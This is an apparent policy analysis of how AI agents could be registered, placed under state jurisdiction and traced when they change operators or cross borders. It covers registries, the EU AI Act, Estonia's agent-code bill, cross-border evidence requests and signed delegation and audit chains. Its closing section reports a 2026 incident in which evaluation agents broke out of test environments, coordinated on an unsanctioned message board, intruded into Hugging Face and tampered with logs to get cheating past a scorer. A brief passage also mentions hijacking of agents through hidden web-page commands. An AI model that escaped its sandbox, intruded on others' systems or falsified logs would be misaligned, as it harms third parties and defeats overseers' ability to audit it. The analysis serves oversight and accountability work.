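Unreported changes are a separate problem from late reports. If operators report a random 90% of handovers, and each missed one stays hidden until the next reported handover, the entry in the second row is right 71% of the time (0.9 × 0.79). Instant reporting would raise that only to 90%. The FAA probably had this problem, since aircraft change owners too rarely for delay alone to make a third of its register inaccurate.

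Given these figures, a registry probably should not record every fast-changing fact. It could record B as the operator, and its rules could require B to keep a signed log of hosts and produce it within minutes on request. The agent could then change servers every hour without making the registry entry wrong. The overseer would depend on B's honesty about its own machines, but would at least know whom to ask.

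### Duties and incentives

An operator that gives up an agent has little reason to report the transfer unless it stands to lose something by staying silent. A legislator could keep the old operator liable for the agent's orders until the registry shows the new one. Arbel and colleagues propose a similar rule for A-corps, whose sale would take effect only once recorded. The old operator would then want to file right away. The rule works less well if the old operator is bankrupt, and the new operator might delay its own filing so that the old one stays liable for a few more days of orders.

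If both operators had to report each handover, the registry would be less likely to miss one. If each files on time with probability 0.8, independently of the other, at least one report arrives on time in 96% of handovers. One report would be enough to alert the registry, which could then ask the other operator to confirm. The requirement would not help if both operators agreed to hide the handover.

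Entries could also expire unless B confirmed each one daily with its current key. A forgotten entry would then lapse within a day instead of staying on the register for years. Software can do this at almost no cost. An honest agent could lose its registration if a server failed overnight, so the registry might first mark the entry as unconfirmed and suspend it only later. Expiry does not expose an operator that keeps confirming false information.

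Checks at the moment of use are probably the strongest incentive. Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. Besides asking B each week where the agent runs, the shop's bank could compare the key that signs each payment with the operator's key in the registry. B could then not pay until somebody had recorded the handover. But this check covers only the fields it compares. B could report itself as operator within minutes and still leave October's model in the entry, because no payment depends on the model field.

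For such fields, the registry's inspectors could request attestation from a few randomly chosen agents each week and compare it with their entries. A false entry could cost the operator part of its bond or its limited liability. If inspectors check a given agent with a probability of 1% a week, an operator that hides a change for a year faces about a 41% chance of a check. To deter this, the penalty would have to be more than about two and a half times what the operator gains in a year from hiding the change, and higher still if an inspection can miss it.

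## Whose rules apply when an agent crosses a border?

A registry can fine operator B for a false entry only if some state has power over B. After the handover, B's office and server are both in Singapore. Estonia still has an interest because the shop is in Tartu, and so does Poland, where a wholesaler lost money. No rule of international law gives an agent a single home state the way a flag gives one to a ship. Several states can therefore claim authority over the same agent on different grounds.

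### Five places that can give a state authority

A state's power to make rules and hear cases can reach far abroad, but its power to enforce the results mostly stops at the border. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless international law permits it. Estonia could pass a law that covers B, and an Estonian court could rule against B, but Estonian police cannot seize a server in Singapore.

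| Place | What the state there can do | Under operator A | Under operator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Seize the machine or switch it off | Germany | Singapore |
| Operator | Order the company to stop the agent, hand over logs or pay | Germany | Singapore |
| Principal | Hold the shop owner to her contracts, or order her to withdraw the agent's authority | Estonia | Estonia |
| Model developer | Order the developer to produce records or cut off access | United States | United States, until B replaces the model |
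| Effect | Protect those who suffered the loss, and restrict access to its market | The supplier's country | The supplier's country |

Only the first two rows change on the day of the handover, but they contain the most direct ways to stop the agent. The fourth row changes a month later, when B switches to the cheaper model. If anyone can download that model's weights, and B runs it on its own server, no developer can cut off access.

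The handover also changes which law governs the shop owner's contract. If the contract doesn't choose a law, an Estonian court would normally apply the law of the service provider's country under the EU's Rome I Regulation. German law would then govern her contract with A, and Singaporean law would govern her contract with B. Her purchases from the Polish wholesaler stay under the same law because neither she nor the wholesaler has moved.

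She can fix some of this in advance through her contract with B. If it gives Estonian courts exclusive authority over disputes, courts in Singapore must in principle enforce an Estonian judgment against B, because Singapore and the EU both belong to the 2005 Hague Convention on Choice of Court Agreements. The clause doesn't help the wholesaler, which has no contract with B and would probably sue the shop instead.

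One existing law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, does apply to the move itself. The agent's memory contains the names and messages of suppliers' staff, so sending it to Singapore counts as an export of personal data. The European Commission has not recognised Singapore's data protection as equivalent to the EU's, so the parties would usually sign the Commission's standard contractual clauses. These identify the exporter and the importer, so they would record the handover from A to B, but they do not give the agent an identifier.

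### The EU registers systems and their providers

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act covers providers that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are established, and deployers established in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU. B's orders for a shop in Tartu would probably count as output used in the EU. The Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for private purposes, so the shop owner may be a deployer too. B may then be the provider if it sells the agent under its own name.

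Article 49 of the Act requires registration mainly for high-risk systems in a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring of individuals, so a system can be covered by the Act without having to be registered. The list does not include buying kettles, but if the shop owner used another agent to screen job applicants, that agent's provider would have to register itself and the system in an EU database before putting the system on the market. The entry contains the provider's name and contact details, the system's trade name and purpose, its status, and the member states where it is available. Public bodies also register their use of such systems, but private deployers do not.

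The entry therefore identifies a product and a company. A thousand running instances would share one entry, and nobody would have to update it when one of them moved from Frankfurt to Singapore. If A and B both ran the same system under licence from a third company, the database would not record the handover. If B sold its own system, B would need its own entry and, as a provider outside the EU, an authorised representative in the EU. An Estonian regulator could then at least contact that representative.

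These duties have also been delayed because they depend on the Act's high-risk rules, which were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply to high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028. Enforcement also requires national authorities. The Commission has criticised Estonia for having no oversight framework, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*, and the responsible minister expects decisions only at the start of the next parliament's term.

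### Estonia's agent code

Estonia has come closest to a national identifier for agents, although its plan shrank considerably within five months. In June 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a proposal from his AI advisory board for an "AI personal identification code". Today, an agent acting for someone usually logs in as that person and gets access to everything (Stan, *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*, 2026). With a separate identity, the person could limit the agent to certain actions, such as viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment or spending up to a fixed sum (ERR News, *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents*, 2026). The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* described agents that would act for people, companies or organisations within auditable limits.

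That plan would have suited the Tartu shop, with its limit of €2,000 a month. The October draft law was much narrower. A private individual could register one additional code, and a central database would show which agent acts on whose behalf. The drafters dropped companies and several agents per person, at least to begin with. According to ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*, economy minister Liina Vahtras stressed that agents would get no identity of their own. The code would belong to a person and mark what an agent does in that person's name.

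If the shop owner trades through a company, the company cannot register the purchasing agent. If she registers it personally, the code can stay the same when A hands the agent to B, because it refers to her. The draft as Vahtras described it does not tie the code to an operator or a host, so a supplier in Portugal would still not know whom to call in Singapore. The two December copies would also need to share a code, or one would have none.

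The government gave the draft a 12-day consultation, and practitioners, public agencies and lawyers criticised it, according to Äripäev's *Vahtras tahab AI-agentide eelnõuga kiiresti edasi liikuda, kriitikud tõmbavad pidurit* (2026). No ministry approved the draft by the deadline. The most detailed objections came from Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital state. In 11 pages of comments, it called the draft deficient and contradictory and said adopting it unchanged would be dangerous.

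Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, argued in ERR's *Cybernetica arendusjuht* that registering an agent is useless unless it also gets its own means of logging in and signing, as secure as an Estonian ID card. If a person and her agent have separate accounts with different rights but both log in with her card, the service can't tell which of them is logging in. The agent can then choose the account with more rights, and Ansper expects that sooner or later it will. Each account therefore needs its own authentication, so someone who runs a hundred agents with separate permissions would need the equivalent of a hundred small ID cards.

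Ansper also doubts that a central register is necessary. Organisations could give agents restricted accounts on their own systems, and much of the technology behind the European digital identity wallet, an app for storing and presenting official credentials, could serve the same purpose. He also points out that the models behind these agents belong mainly to American and Chinese companies. Estonia could therefore register every agent in the country and still have no control over the models that make their decisions.

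The lawyer Mõtsküla, in *tehisaruagendid vajavad kaelarihmu, mitte passe*, argues against the identity code itself. He writes that a number identifies the thing it is attached to, but not who pays when something goes wrong. He wants counterparties to know that they are dealing with an agent, the agent's powers to be limited, and its authorisation to identify a responsible person or company. He compares this to a dog's collar, which names the owner and gives the dog no status. The October draft moved towards his view by dropping separate identities, but it left open the question he cares about most, which is who answers for an agent's mistakes. The Estonian Association of Information Technology and Telecommunications complained about this and wanted certainty that the person does.

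Foreigners may be able to use the scheme too. Estonia gives digital identities to "e-residents", entrepreneurs who can live anywhere. The public administration expert Kivipuur writes in *kas loovutame oma isiku- ja tahtevabaduse algoritmidele?* that the Competition Authority objected because nobody had assessed the economic risks and benefits of offering them agent codes. If they were offered codes, an e-resident in Brazil could hold an Estonian code for an agent that runs in Singapore on an American model. Estonia would know the person's name but might have no practical way to stop the agent.

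Vahtras replied that the law creates an opportunity and obliges nobody to use it. She wanted to change the law first because, in her experience, legislation often holds up innovation, and technical working groups were already designing the system. If they found it too difficult or expensive, the state could abandon the plan at little cost. This is a fair answer to the complaint about wasted money, but a weaker one to Ansper's objection. If services began to trust a code without authentication, anyone who learned the shop owner's code could attach it to a sham order.

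The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November 2026. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that it amends the Public Information Act, which governs state databases. The bill's stated aim is to distinguish a person's acts from an agent's and to keep the agent's acts safe, controllable and linked to a particular person (Деловые ведомости, *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику*, 2026). The newspaper also reports that supporters call the plan bold and critics call it a publicity stunt.

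The bill still needs three readings in the Riigikogu, the Estonian parliament. Vahtras had hoped to amend the law by the end of the year, but ERR News' *Opposition stalls 2027 budget and climate law debates* reported that only two sitting weeks would remain in 2026 after the coming recess. Opposition parties were blocking committee agendas over other legislation at the time. Estonia elects a new parliament in March 2027, and any bill the current parliament has not passed by then will lapse.

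### Other national and international measures

Russia's economy ministry has made the most complete proposal for identifying who is involved when an agent acts. Its draft strategy on digital platforms would let people delegate tasks to AI agents, such as finding and buying goods on an online marketplace. Kommersant's *Минэкономразвития предложило определить правила заключения сделок ИИ-агентами* reports that the government would have to write rules for identifying the program, its operator and the person it acts for, and for dividing liability among them. The ministry wants to test the rules in an experimental legal regime first. iXBT's *Минэкономразвития предложило определить правовой статус ИИ-агентов при заключении сделок от имени владельцев* (2026) reports that the ministry presented the strategy, which runs to 2036, on 23 November and has sent it to the government. The rules have not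 been written yet, and the strategy, as reported, doesn't cover an agent's move to a foreign operator.

China uses technical standards. Its standard on agent interconnection covers how agents from different companies connect, so its natural unit is the individual agent. Chinese national standards can be mandatory, recommended or merely guidance, and none is binding on its own in Singapore, though a Chinese company could contractually require its foreign partners to follow one. China has also adopted identifiers for robots in factories and other facilities so that people can trace a robot and find its owner, according to Arab48's *إستونيا تتجه لمنح وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي هويات رقمية مستقلة* (2026). Inspectors can physically check a robot, as they can a ship.

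In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a project on agent identity in February 2026 with a concept paper on how organisations can identify and authorise software agents. It builds on existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, and focuses on agents that an organisation uses within its own systems. Here too, the identity belongs to the agent and is linked to whoever authorised it. NIST's guidance is normally voluntary for private companies. A company could use it to recognise its own agents in several countries, but it would not require A to report a handover to B.

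The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, is at an earlier stage. Its work on agents is in a focus group, a temporary body that anyone from a member country can join. Under ITU rules, a focus group cannot adopt standards, so it hands reports to a permanent study group. The study group may turn them into Recommendations, which bind companies only where national law adopts them. The ITU would be a natural place to agree on a common identifier because it already manages telephone country codes worldwide, but operators don't have to report anything to a focus group.

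Proposals in Argentina and Delaware would create legal entities for agents, so the proposals would identify a company. According to Arab48, the Argentine proposals, which are still under discussion, would let AI agents run companies within a defined legal framework. Like an A-corp, such a company would keep its registration and debts if its agent moved to a server in Singapore, but the registration would not show where the agent runs.

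Delaware would matter out of proportion to its size because about two-thirds of the largest American companies are incorporated there. A Delaware company must keep a "registered agent", a person or firm in the state that accepts court papers. The wholesaler would therefore have somewhere to send a claim, but it might not learn who owns the company, because Delaware does not require the owners' names in the public filing that creates a limited liability company. In March 2025, the US Treasury also exempted domestic companies from reporting their owners to it.

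| Measure | What it identifies | Stage in late 2026 | Effect on a transfer abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system and its provider | Duties for listed uses postponed to December 2027 | Foreign providers can be covered, but no report when one instance moves |
| Estonia's agent code | A person who uses an agent | Cabinet approved the bill | The code stays with the person; no operator attached |
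| Russia's draft strategy | The program, operator and principal | With the government | No rule proposed |
| China's interconnection standard | An agent | Technical standard | No force of its own abroad |
| NIST's project | An agent within an organisation | Guidance in preparation | No duty to report |
| ITU focus group | No identifier in force | Preparatory work | None |
| Argentine and Delaware proposals | A company | Proposals | The company stays registered; the agent's location may remain unknown |

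An identifier for a person or a company remains valid after the agent moves to Singapore because it depends little on where the agent runs or who runs it. For the same reason, it does not help an overseer find the machine running the agent.

### How one state obtains another's records

An Estonian prosecutor who suspects the agent of fraud may need A's logs from October and B's from December. If a foreign registry publishes the operator's name, she can read it immediately. She needs a legal route to get the logs and any registry fields that aren't public. Which route she uses, and therefore how long it takes, depends on whether the case is criminal or civil and whether the records are in the EU.

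| Route | What it can obtain | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Automated query between national registers | Agreed registry fields | Seconds |
| European Production Order | Data from a service provider active in the EU, in a criminal case | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency |
| European Investigation Order | Most kinds of evidence in another participating EU state, in a criminal case | Up to 120 days |
| Request between EU courts | Evidence for a civil case | 90 days |
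| Mutual legal assistance | Evidence outside the EU, in a criminal case | About 10 months on average |
| Hague Evidence Convention | Evidence in another member country, in a civil case | No fixed deadline |

The ten-month estimate comes from the European Commission, which used it in 2018 to argue for a faster procedure. In mutual legal assistance, a prosecutor sends a request to a central authority at home, which forwards it to its counterpart abroad. Officials there check it against their own law and pass it to a local prosecutor or court, which orders the company to produce the records. The answer returns the same way. Translation adds time, and a prosecutor whose request is incomplete may have to start again.

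While a request is pending, the agent may move on and the records may disappear. The AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, so an operator could lawfully delete them four months before an average request succeeds. The purchasing agent is not high-risk, so even that minimum does not apply to it. A prosecutor can ask the foreign state to preserve data while it considers the full request. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime provides for such preservation for at least 60 days, but Singapore had not joined the convention by 2025.

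The European Production Order, available since 18 August 2026, avoids most of the chain. The prosecutor sends the order directly to the provider's office or legal representative in the EU, with a judge's approval for the more sensitive data. The order applies to foreign companies that offer services in the EU, wherever they store the data. A company that ignores one risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover. B's cloud company would almost certainly fall under the regulation if it has European customers. It is less clear whether B itself would, because the regulation covers a company that processes data for users only if storage is a defining part of the service. B can also object that Singaporean law forbids disclosure, and a court in Estonia would then have to review the conflict.

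Investigators could also seek records from the model developer. Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must produce data in its control even if it keeps the data abroad. American investigators could thus demand records of the agent's requests to the model in Virginia without asking Singapore. Estonia would still have to ask the United States. The records would show what the agent sent to the model, but perhaps not which orders it then placed.

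States can exchange registry data much faster if they agree on the fields beforehand. Police in one EU country can use linked national vehicle registers to look up the owner and insurer of a car registered in another. Estonia and Finland have also connected their X-Road systems, which carry queries between government databases. A similar link between agent registries would let the prosecutor look up B's name in seconds, but not B's logs, because no registry holds those.

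The shop owner can rely less on the procedure by requiring B to send her a signed copy of its logs every day. An Estonian court could then order her to produce them, even if B had shut down. B could still omit an entry, but it would have to do so that day, before it knew which orders would lead to a dispute.

### Would operators choose the most lenient register?

If each state sets its own rules, an operator can compare them before choosing where to register. Joining a strict register takes the operator time and money and exposes it to complaints, but mainly benefits strangers whom the agent might harm. Registers earn fees, so a small state can attract business by asking fewer questions. Stricter states may then relax their own rules to keep operators at home. Moving an agent costs far less than moving a factory, so on this argument competition between states should be especially fierce.

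The usual evidence comes from shipping. Owners began moving ships to Panama's register in the 1920s, partly to avoid American labour costs and Prohibition. A "flag of convenience" now means the flag of a country with which the owner has little or no connection. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade body, foreign-flagged ships make up about 70% of the world fleet's carrying capacity, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of it.

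These figures show that owners shop around, but not that they seek poor oversight. Low taxes and the freedom to hire cheaper crews explain much of the choice. Port inspectors in Europe and the North Atlantic have long placed Liberia and the Marshall Islands on their list of flags with good safety records. The evidence on scrapping is more worrying. EU law requires ships under EU flags to go to approved recycling yards, and many owners have escaped this safety duty by switching to a non-EU flag shortly before a ship's last voyage so that they could sell it to a cheaper yard.

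Agents may resemble the scrapped ships more than the ordinary fleet. An agent has no crew to pay, and its operator's taxes need not depend on where the agent is registered. Agent registers would differ mainly in what operators must disclose and who pays for harm, so operators would compare them on those points. But a lenient register attracts honest operators only if somebody accepts its entries. A flag lets a ship enter ports around the world, whereas the wholesaler in Poland has no duty to deal with an agent from any register.

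States could therefore attach duties to market access. They already do this in shipping through port state control. Since 1982, European maritime authorities have inspected foreign ships in their ports under a common agreement, and they can detain a dangerous ship whatever its flag. They share the results, inspect ships more often if their flag has a poor record, and can ban repeat offenders. For agents, an EU law could require banks to accept payments only from an agent whose registered operator is known and reachable. B would then need an adequate entry to buy kettles for Tartu, even if its home state required nothing.

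Making market access conditional on following local rules would suit the purchasing agent because it has to pay, but an agent that sends spam or copies data may never deal with a bank. A website also cannot apply a border rule to an agent it mistakes for a human visitor. Market access is a stronger tool for the EU than for Estonia alone, since an operator might give up Estonia's 1.3 million potential customers.

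Mutual recognition would spare honest operators from registering in every country. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, states must recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness if the requirements behind them meet the international minimum. An agent registered in Germany could likewise operate in Singapore under its German entry if both states recognised each other's registers. But the most lenient recognised register could then set the standard for all, so each state needs a way to withdraw recognition if a register's checks lapse. Estonia's critics have a practical point, because EU states have agreed to accept one another's digital identity wallets. An authorisation in wallet format could therefore be used across the EU more easily than a code from an Estonian database, though Singapore is not part of that arrangement.

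Recognition depends on minimum standards, and shipping also shows how weak these can be. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define one. A 1986 convention was meant to specify the link, but too few states ratified it for it to enter into force. In the 1999 *Saiga* case, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that the requirement is meant to make flag states carry out their duties, and does not let other states refuse to recognise a ship's registration.

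Safety treaties have done better because they specify what port inspectors must check. Several also say that ships from countries outside the treaty must get "no more favourable treatment" than other ships, so an owner gains little by registering a ship in one of those countries. A treaty on agents could use the same clause with a short list of required fields: the operator, the principal, a contact who can stop the agent, and the previous register. When an agent moved to another country, the old register would keep its entry open until the new register confirmed that it had taken over the record. Countries might take many years to agree on this, but the EU could apply the list to payments in its own market in the meantime.

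## How is a harmful act traced to an agent and the people behind it?

Rules that keep operators within legal reach help a victim only once someone has shown whose agent did the damage. Suppose that on the night of 20 December the Portuguese supplier receives 300 orders for kettles, all signed with PA-47's key, and packs 40 of them before a clerk notices that the delivery addresses don't exist. By then, operator B is running two instances in Singapore on the cheaper model. An investigator would start with the supplier's log and work backwards.

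### From the supplier's log to the shop owner

| Link | Evidence | Who holds it | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected system | Time, content, network address and signature of each request | The supplier | Requests with this content arrived at this time | Who sent them |
| Identifier or address | The key listed for PA-47 that night; the customer who rented the address | The shop owner's DID record; the cloud company | Someone with B's key signed, and the traffic came from B's machine | Which instance it was |
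| Operator's log | Which process requested each signature | B | Which instance sent the orders | Why it sent them |
| Instance | Instructions, memory, web pages it read, the model's replies | B, and perhaps the model's developer | What led to the orders | Whether anyone had permitted them |
| Delegation chain | Signed grants of authority | Each party that gave or received one | What each agent was allowed to do | Whether the principal wanted this act |
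| Principal | Contract, payment account, identity check | B and the bank | Whom the agent was acting for | Who is at fault |

Both instances use the same key, so only B's records show which of them requested a signature at 02:14:07. If the supplier's clock and B's clock differ by thirty seconds, and both instances were placing orders in that minute, the investigator may pick the wrong one. A unique number in each request, which both companies record, would avoid the problem.

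B also has the most to lose from what its log contains, but the investigator can check the log against records that B doesn't control, such as the supplier's copy of each request and the cloud company's list of running machines. If B has deleted everything, she may have to infer the sender from its behaviour, which is much weaker evidence.

Sometimes the trail seems to end at the supplier. If the shop owner had given the agent her personal password, the supplier's log would show an ordinary customer logging in. In August 2026, NIST noticed that people were sharing too many of their own credentials with their agents, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

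Finding the shop owner doesn't settle who is at fault. If a web page with hidden commands caused the orders, she is a victim too, and only the record of what the instance read would show this. Chan and colleagues note that liability may change if a third party has hijacked an instance. The thin identity that Arbel and colleagues want would give a court the owner's name, but the court would still need the rest of the evidence.

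### Scam calls through several operators

In the kettle case, B holds most of the records. Chan and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates several sub-agents, possibly with different operators, and each sub-agent calls victims through a telephone company. Each sub-agent gives the company an ID that names the sub-agent's operator and links to the original agent's ID. The company stores the sub-agent's ID in the call detail record, its entry for that call.

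When victims complain, the telephone company notifies the police. The police look up the call records and contact the sub-agents' operators, perhaps with a warrant for their logs. The links from the sub-agents lead to the original agent, whose operator can identify the user.

The main alternative is to trace the sub-agents' IP addresses, if the telephone company recorded them. The table shows how the two searches might go.

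| Step | With linked IDs | By IP address |
|---|---|---|
| Read the call record | Names the sub-agent's operator and the original agent | Gives a network address |
| First request | The sub-agent's operator, for its logs | The internet provider or cloud company, for the customer behind the address |
| Second request | The original agent's operator, for the user | The sub-agent's operator, for the account that started it |
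| Third request | None | The original agent's operator, for the user |

Chan and colleagues conclude that the IDs they propose could save time in an investigation, but would not necessarily make an impossible one possible. The time saved could still decide a case if a log is about to be deleted. An IP address may also lead to a machine that runs agents for thousands of customers, in which case the police still depend on the machine operator's internal records.

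The scenario assumes that the sub-agents pass on an accurate link to their parent. A sub-agent's operator can see that a customer has started an agent, but may not realise that the customer is an agent on another company's platform. A scammer could tell the original agent to leave out the link. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that users could choose operators that don't use IDs or run agents themselves, and suggest that telephone companies could require an ID before providing access. Every sub-agent would then have an ID, but one without a parent link would look like an agent that a person had started directly.

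### Signed delegation records

Operators could make it harder to hide the parent by accepting work from another agent only with a signed delegation record, a credential that also contains a hash of the grant it was issued under. For example, the shop owner signs a grant of €2,000 a month to PA-47. PA-47 signs a grant of €300 for one lorry to the freight company's agent, which signs a grant of €250 to a haulier's agent. Anyone with all three records can verify the signatures back to the shop owner.

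If someone books ten lorries in the shop's name, the records show that the shop owner's side authorised only one, but the investigator still needs the logs to show that the haulier's agent made the bookings.

An agent's grants can together exceed its own limit, even if each is narrower than the grant above it. For example, PA-47 has a limit of €2,000 but could grant €300 to each of seven agents, for a total of €2,100. A supplier who sees only one of the seven chains cannot detect this, so PA-47's operator has to keep a running total.

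IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an Internet-Draft, explains why current access tokens are poorly suited to this. Their permissions are typically fixed when they are issued. If an agent passes its authority on, often only the issuer's own policy prevents a later grant from exceeding an earlier one, and an outsider cannot verify from the token that the limit was kept. A company that receives a request from another company's agent also has to judge authority it did not issue, generally without an agreement between the two companies for that interaction.

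A valid grant may not reflect what the principal wanted in a particular case. The €300 grant, for instance, doesn't show whether the shop owner wanted the lorry on Christmas Eve. Biometric Update reports that Dominic Forrest of the identity company iProov raised this problem at the Authenticate 2026 conference, describing agents that can show a valid login although nobody has verified the specific intent behind their request. According to the same report, the existing law of delegation was written for human representatives, such as estate agents, and current legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents comes from credit card rules.

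### Chaining the records together

Delegation records cover what an agent was allowed to do. *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) proposes signed records of what agents actually did, linked so that later changes to the records are visible. AGTP is a proposed protocol for requests between agents and services.

Under the proposal, each agent starts with a signed founding document, the Agent Genesis, which names the owner who answers for it. The agent's identifier is a hash of this document:

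Agent-ID = SHA-256(Agent Genesis),

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Every request carries the Agent-ID, the Owner-ID and a new Request-ID that the caller generates. The agent that answers adds a Response-ID, and an Action-ID if it has changed something, such as booking a lorry. If a governance system checked the action first, an Evaluation-ID refers to the check and a Decision-ID to the verdict.

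The answering agent signs these identifiers together in one record. The hash of the signed record is its Audit-ID, which the agent must include in its next record:

*a*ₙ = SHA-256(*r*ₙ), where *r*ₙ contains *a*ₙ₋₁.

The agent's first record contains 64 zeros in place of an earlier hash. If the freight company alters record 40 of 100, *a*₄₀ changes and no longer matches the value in record 41.

But the freight company has the signing key, so it could alter record 40 and re-sign records 40 through 100. An auditor would notice only if somebody outside the company had kept one of the old Audit-IDs. Customers should have some, because each signed answer comes with one. Hood does not put Audit-IDs in a shared public log, so two customers who received different chains would have to compare their copies to find out.

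An investigator would need records from several parties to use the scheme. The Request-ID is in the caller's log, the signed record is in the answering agent's store, and the reasons for the decision are in the governance system.

If an agent's action depends on another agent's, its record must include the other agent's Agent-ID and Audit-ID, and should include the address where that agent's records were available. A record can point only to earlier records, because it can only contain the hash of one that already exists. When PA-47 asks the freight agent for a lorry, the freight agent signs its answer before PA-47 can record the result, so PA-47's record can point to the answer but not the reverse. An investigator who starts with the lorry therefore has to match the Request-ID to the log of whoever sent the request.

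The answering agent's record normally contains its own Agent-ID and Owner-ID. It can identify the person who delegated the request only if the server validated a credential from outside the protocol. PA-47 mostly sends requests rather than answering them, so most of the signed records about its orders would be in its suppliers' chains.

Hood would treat any break in a chain as evidence of forgery or omission, and would bar auditors from relying on the record. This discourages selective deletion, but a server crash that loses one record could also break the chain. The proposal is an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted. Hood published the second revision on 1 June 2026, and it expires on 3 December.

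### The discussion at IETF 127

In May 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested an IETF "birds of a feather" (BoF) session because complex communication between agents makes it difficult to audit them and hold anyone accountable. The IETF uses BoFs to explore a problem before deciding whether to form a working group. It declined the request on 6 July, but an AUDIT BoF took place in November at IETF 127 in San Francisco, where participants discussed whether the IETF should take up this kind of work.

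The IETF agenda allotted 90 minutes, including 30 for open discussion of the scope and charter, and excluded presentations of particular solutions. Three speakers had five minutes each to describe uses by individuals, uses by companies that set up cloud services, and uses in auditing audio and text. Another item covered the difference between logging and auditing.

That difference is central to *Agent Auditing Architecture*, an IETF Internet-Draft from May 2026. Its auditing layer would add records that connect separate log entries into a verifiable trail from the user's intent to the final act, even if the delegation chain changes along the way. The draft's use cases include payments by agents and long-running autonomous agents. AUDIT's proposers, who signed as Mirja and Henk, told the OAuth working group that AUDIT would probably depend on the group's work on authorisation and delegation.

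Flanagan describes a related discussion at the meeting, in a joint session of the OAuth group and WIMSE, a group that works on identity for software running across several systems. They discussed what a service needs to know when it deals with a sub-agent that another agent created for part of a task. She argues that not everyone in a transaction needs all the information. For an investigation, it could be enough for the service to store a reference that it can't interpret itself but that an investigator can follow later.

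A birds-of-a-feather (BoF) session cannot adopt a standard, and there is still little agreement on what to record. NIST received about 650 responses to its February concept paper on agent identity. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said that more respondents wanted to develop existing standards than to replace them. He also said that tools such as SPIFFE and WIMSE can help trace delegated actions across boundaries. Biometric Update concludes that the industry has ideas for providing the evidence needed to trace actions, but still has to work out which evidence to require and when.

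### Hugging Face and Medicare

The Hugging Face intrusion is the best-documented real case, although OpenAI was both the operator and the main source of evidence.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7–13 July | Agents in an OpenAI security evaluation coordinate and break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
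| 21 July | OpenAI publishes a notice about the incident |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish an independent investigation |

Hugging Face had the evidence of what the intruders did, and its investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the logs. OpenAI had the records of its own agents, and the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates its finding to 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI completed an internal investigation and contacted Hugging Face to have credentials revoked, then learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Each company had separately identified the same credentials, and they established who was responsible by comparing their findings. Willison's account draws on OpenAI's presentation at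 the Black Hat security conference on 5 August.

A week is fast, but the result depended on OpenAI examining its records and then contacting Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The agents had also accessed other companies' systems. A victim without detailed logs might have waited much longer for an answer.

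Investigators then had to work out which agents had taken part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to one internal research model among several in the evaluations, but many instances were using that model. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board. METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack. Without records for each agent, OpenAI could have accepted responsibility but could not have identified which agents took part.

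The independent check was limited in time and scope. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff members and one from Redwood worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the earlier warning signs were largely outside their task. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions that METR marks.

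A log is weaker evidence if the agent it describes can write to it. Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs so that the evaluation's scoring program would accept their cheating, though this doesn't mean they falsified the records the investigators used. According to OpenAI (2026), outside advisers including the security company CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's account of the models' actions in both companies' networks. Comparing logs from two networks is a better test than reading logs from only one, because an agent or company would have to falsify both in the same way.

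Once the companies had made the link, the people behind the agents were easy to find, because OpenAI had developed the models, run the agents and set their tasks. OpenAI described the agents' actions as misaligned with those tasks, so a delegation record would have shown permission for an evaluation but not for an intrusion. OpenAI was still the agents' operator when they acted on other companies' systems.

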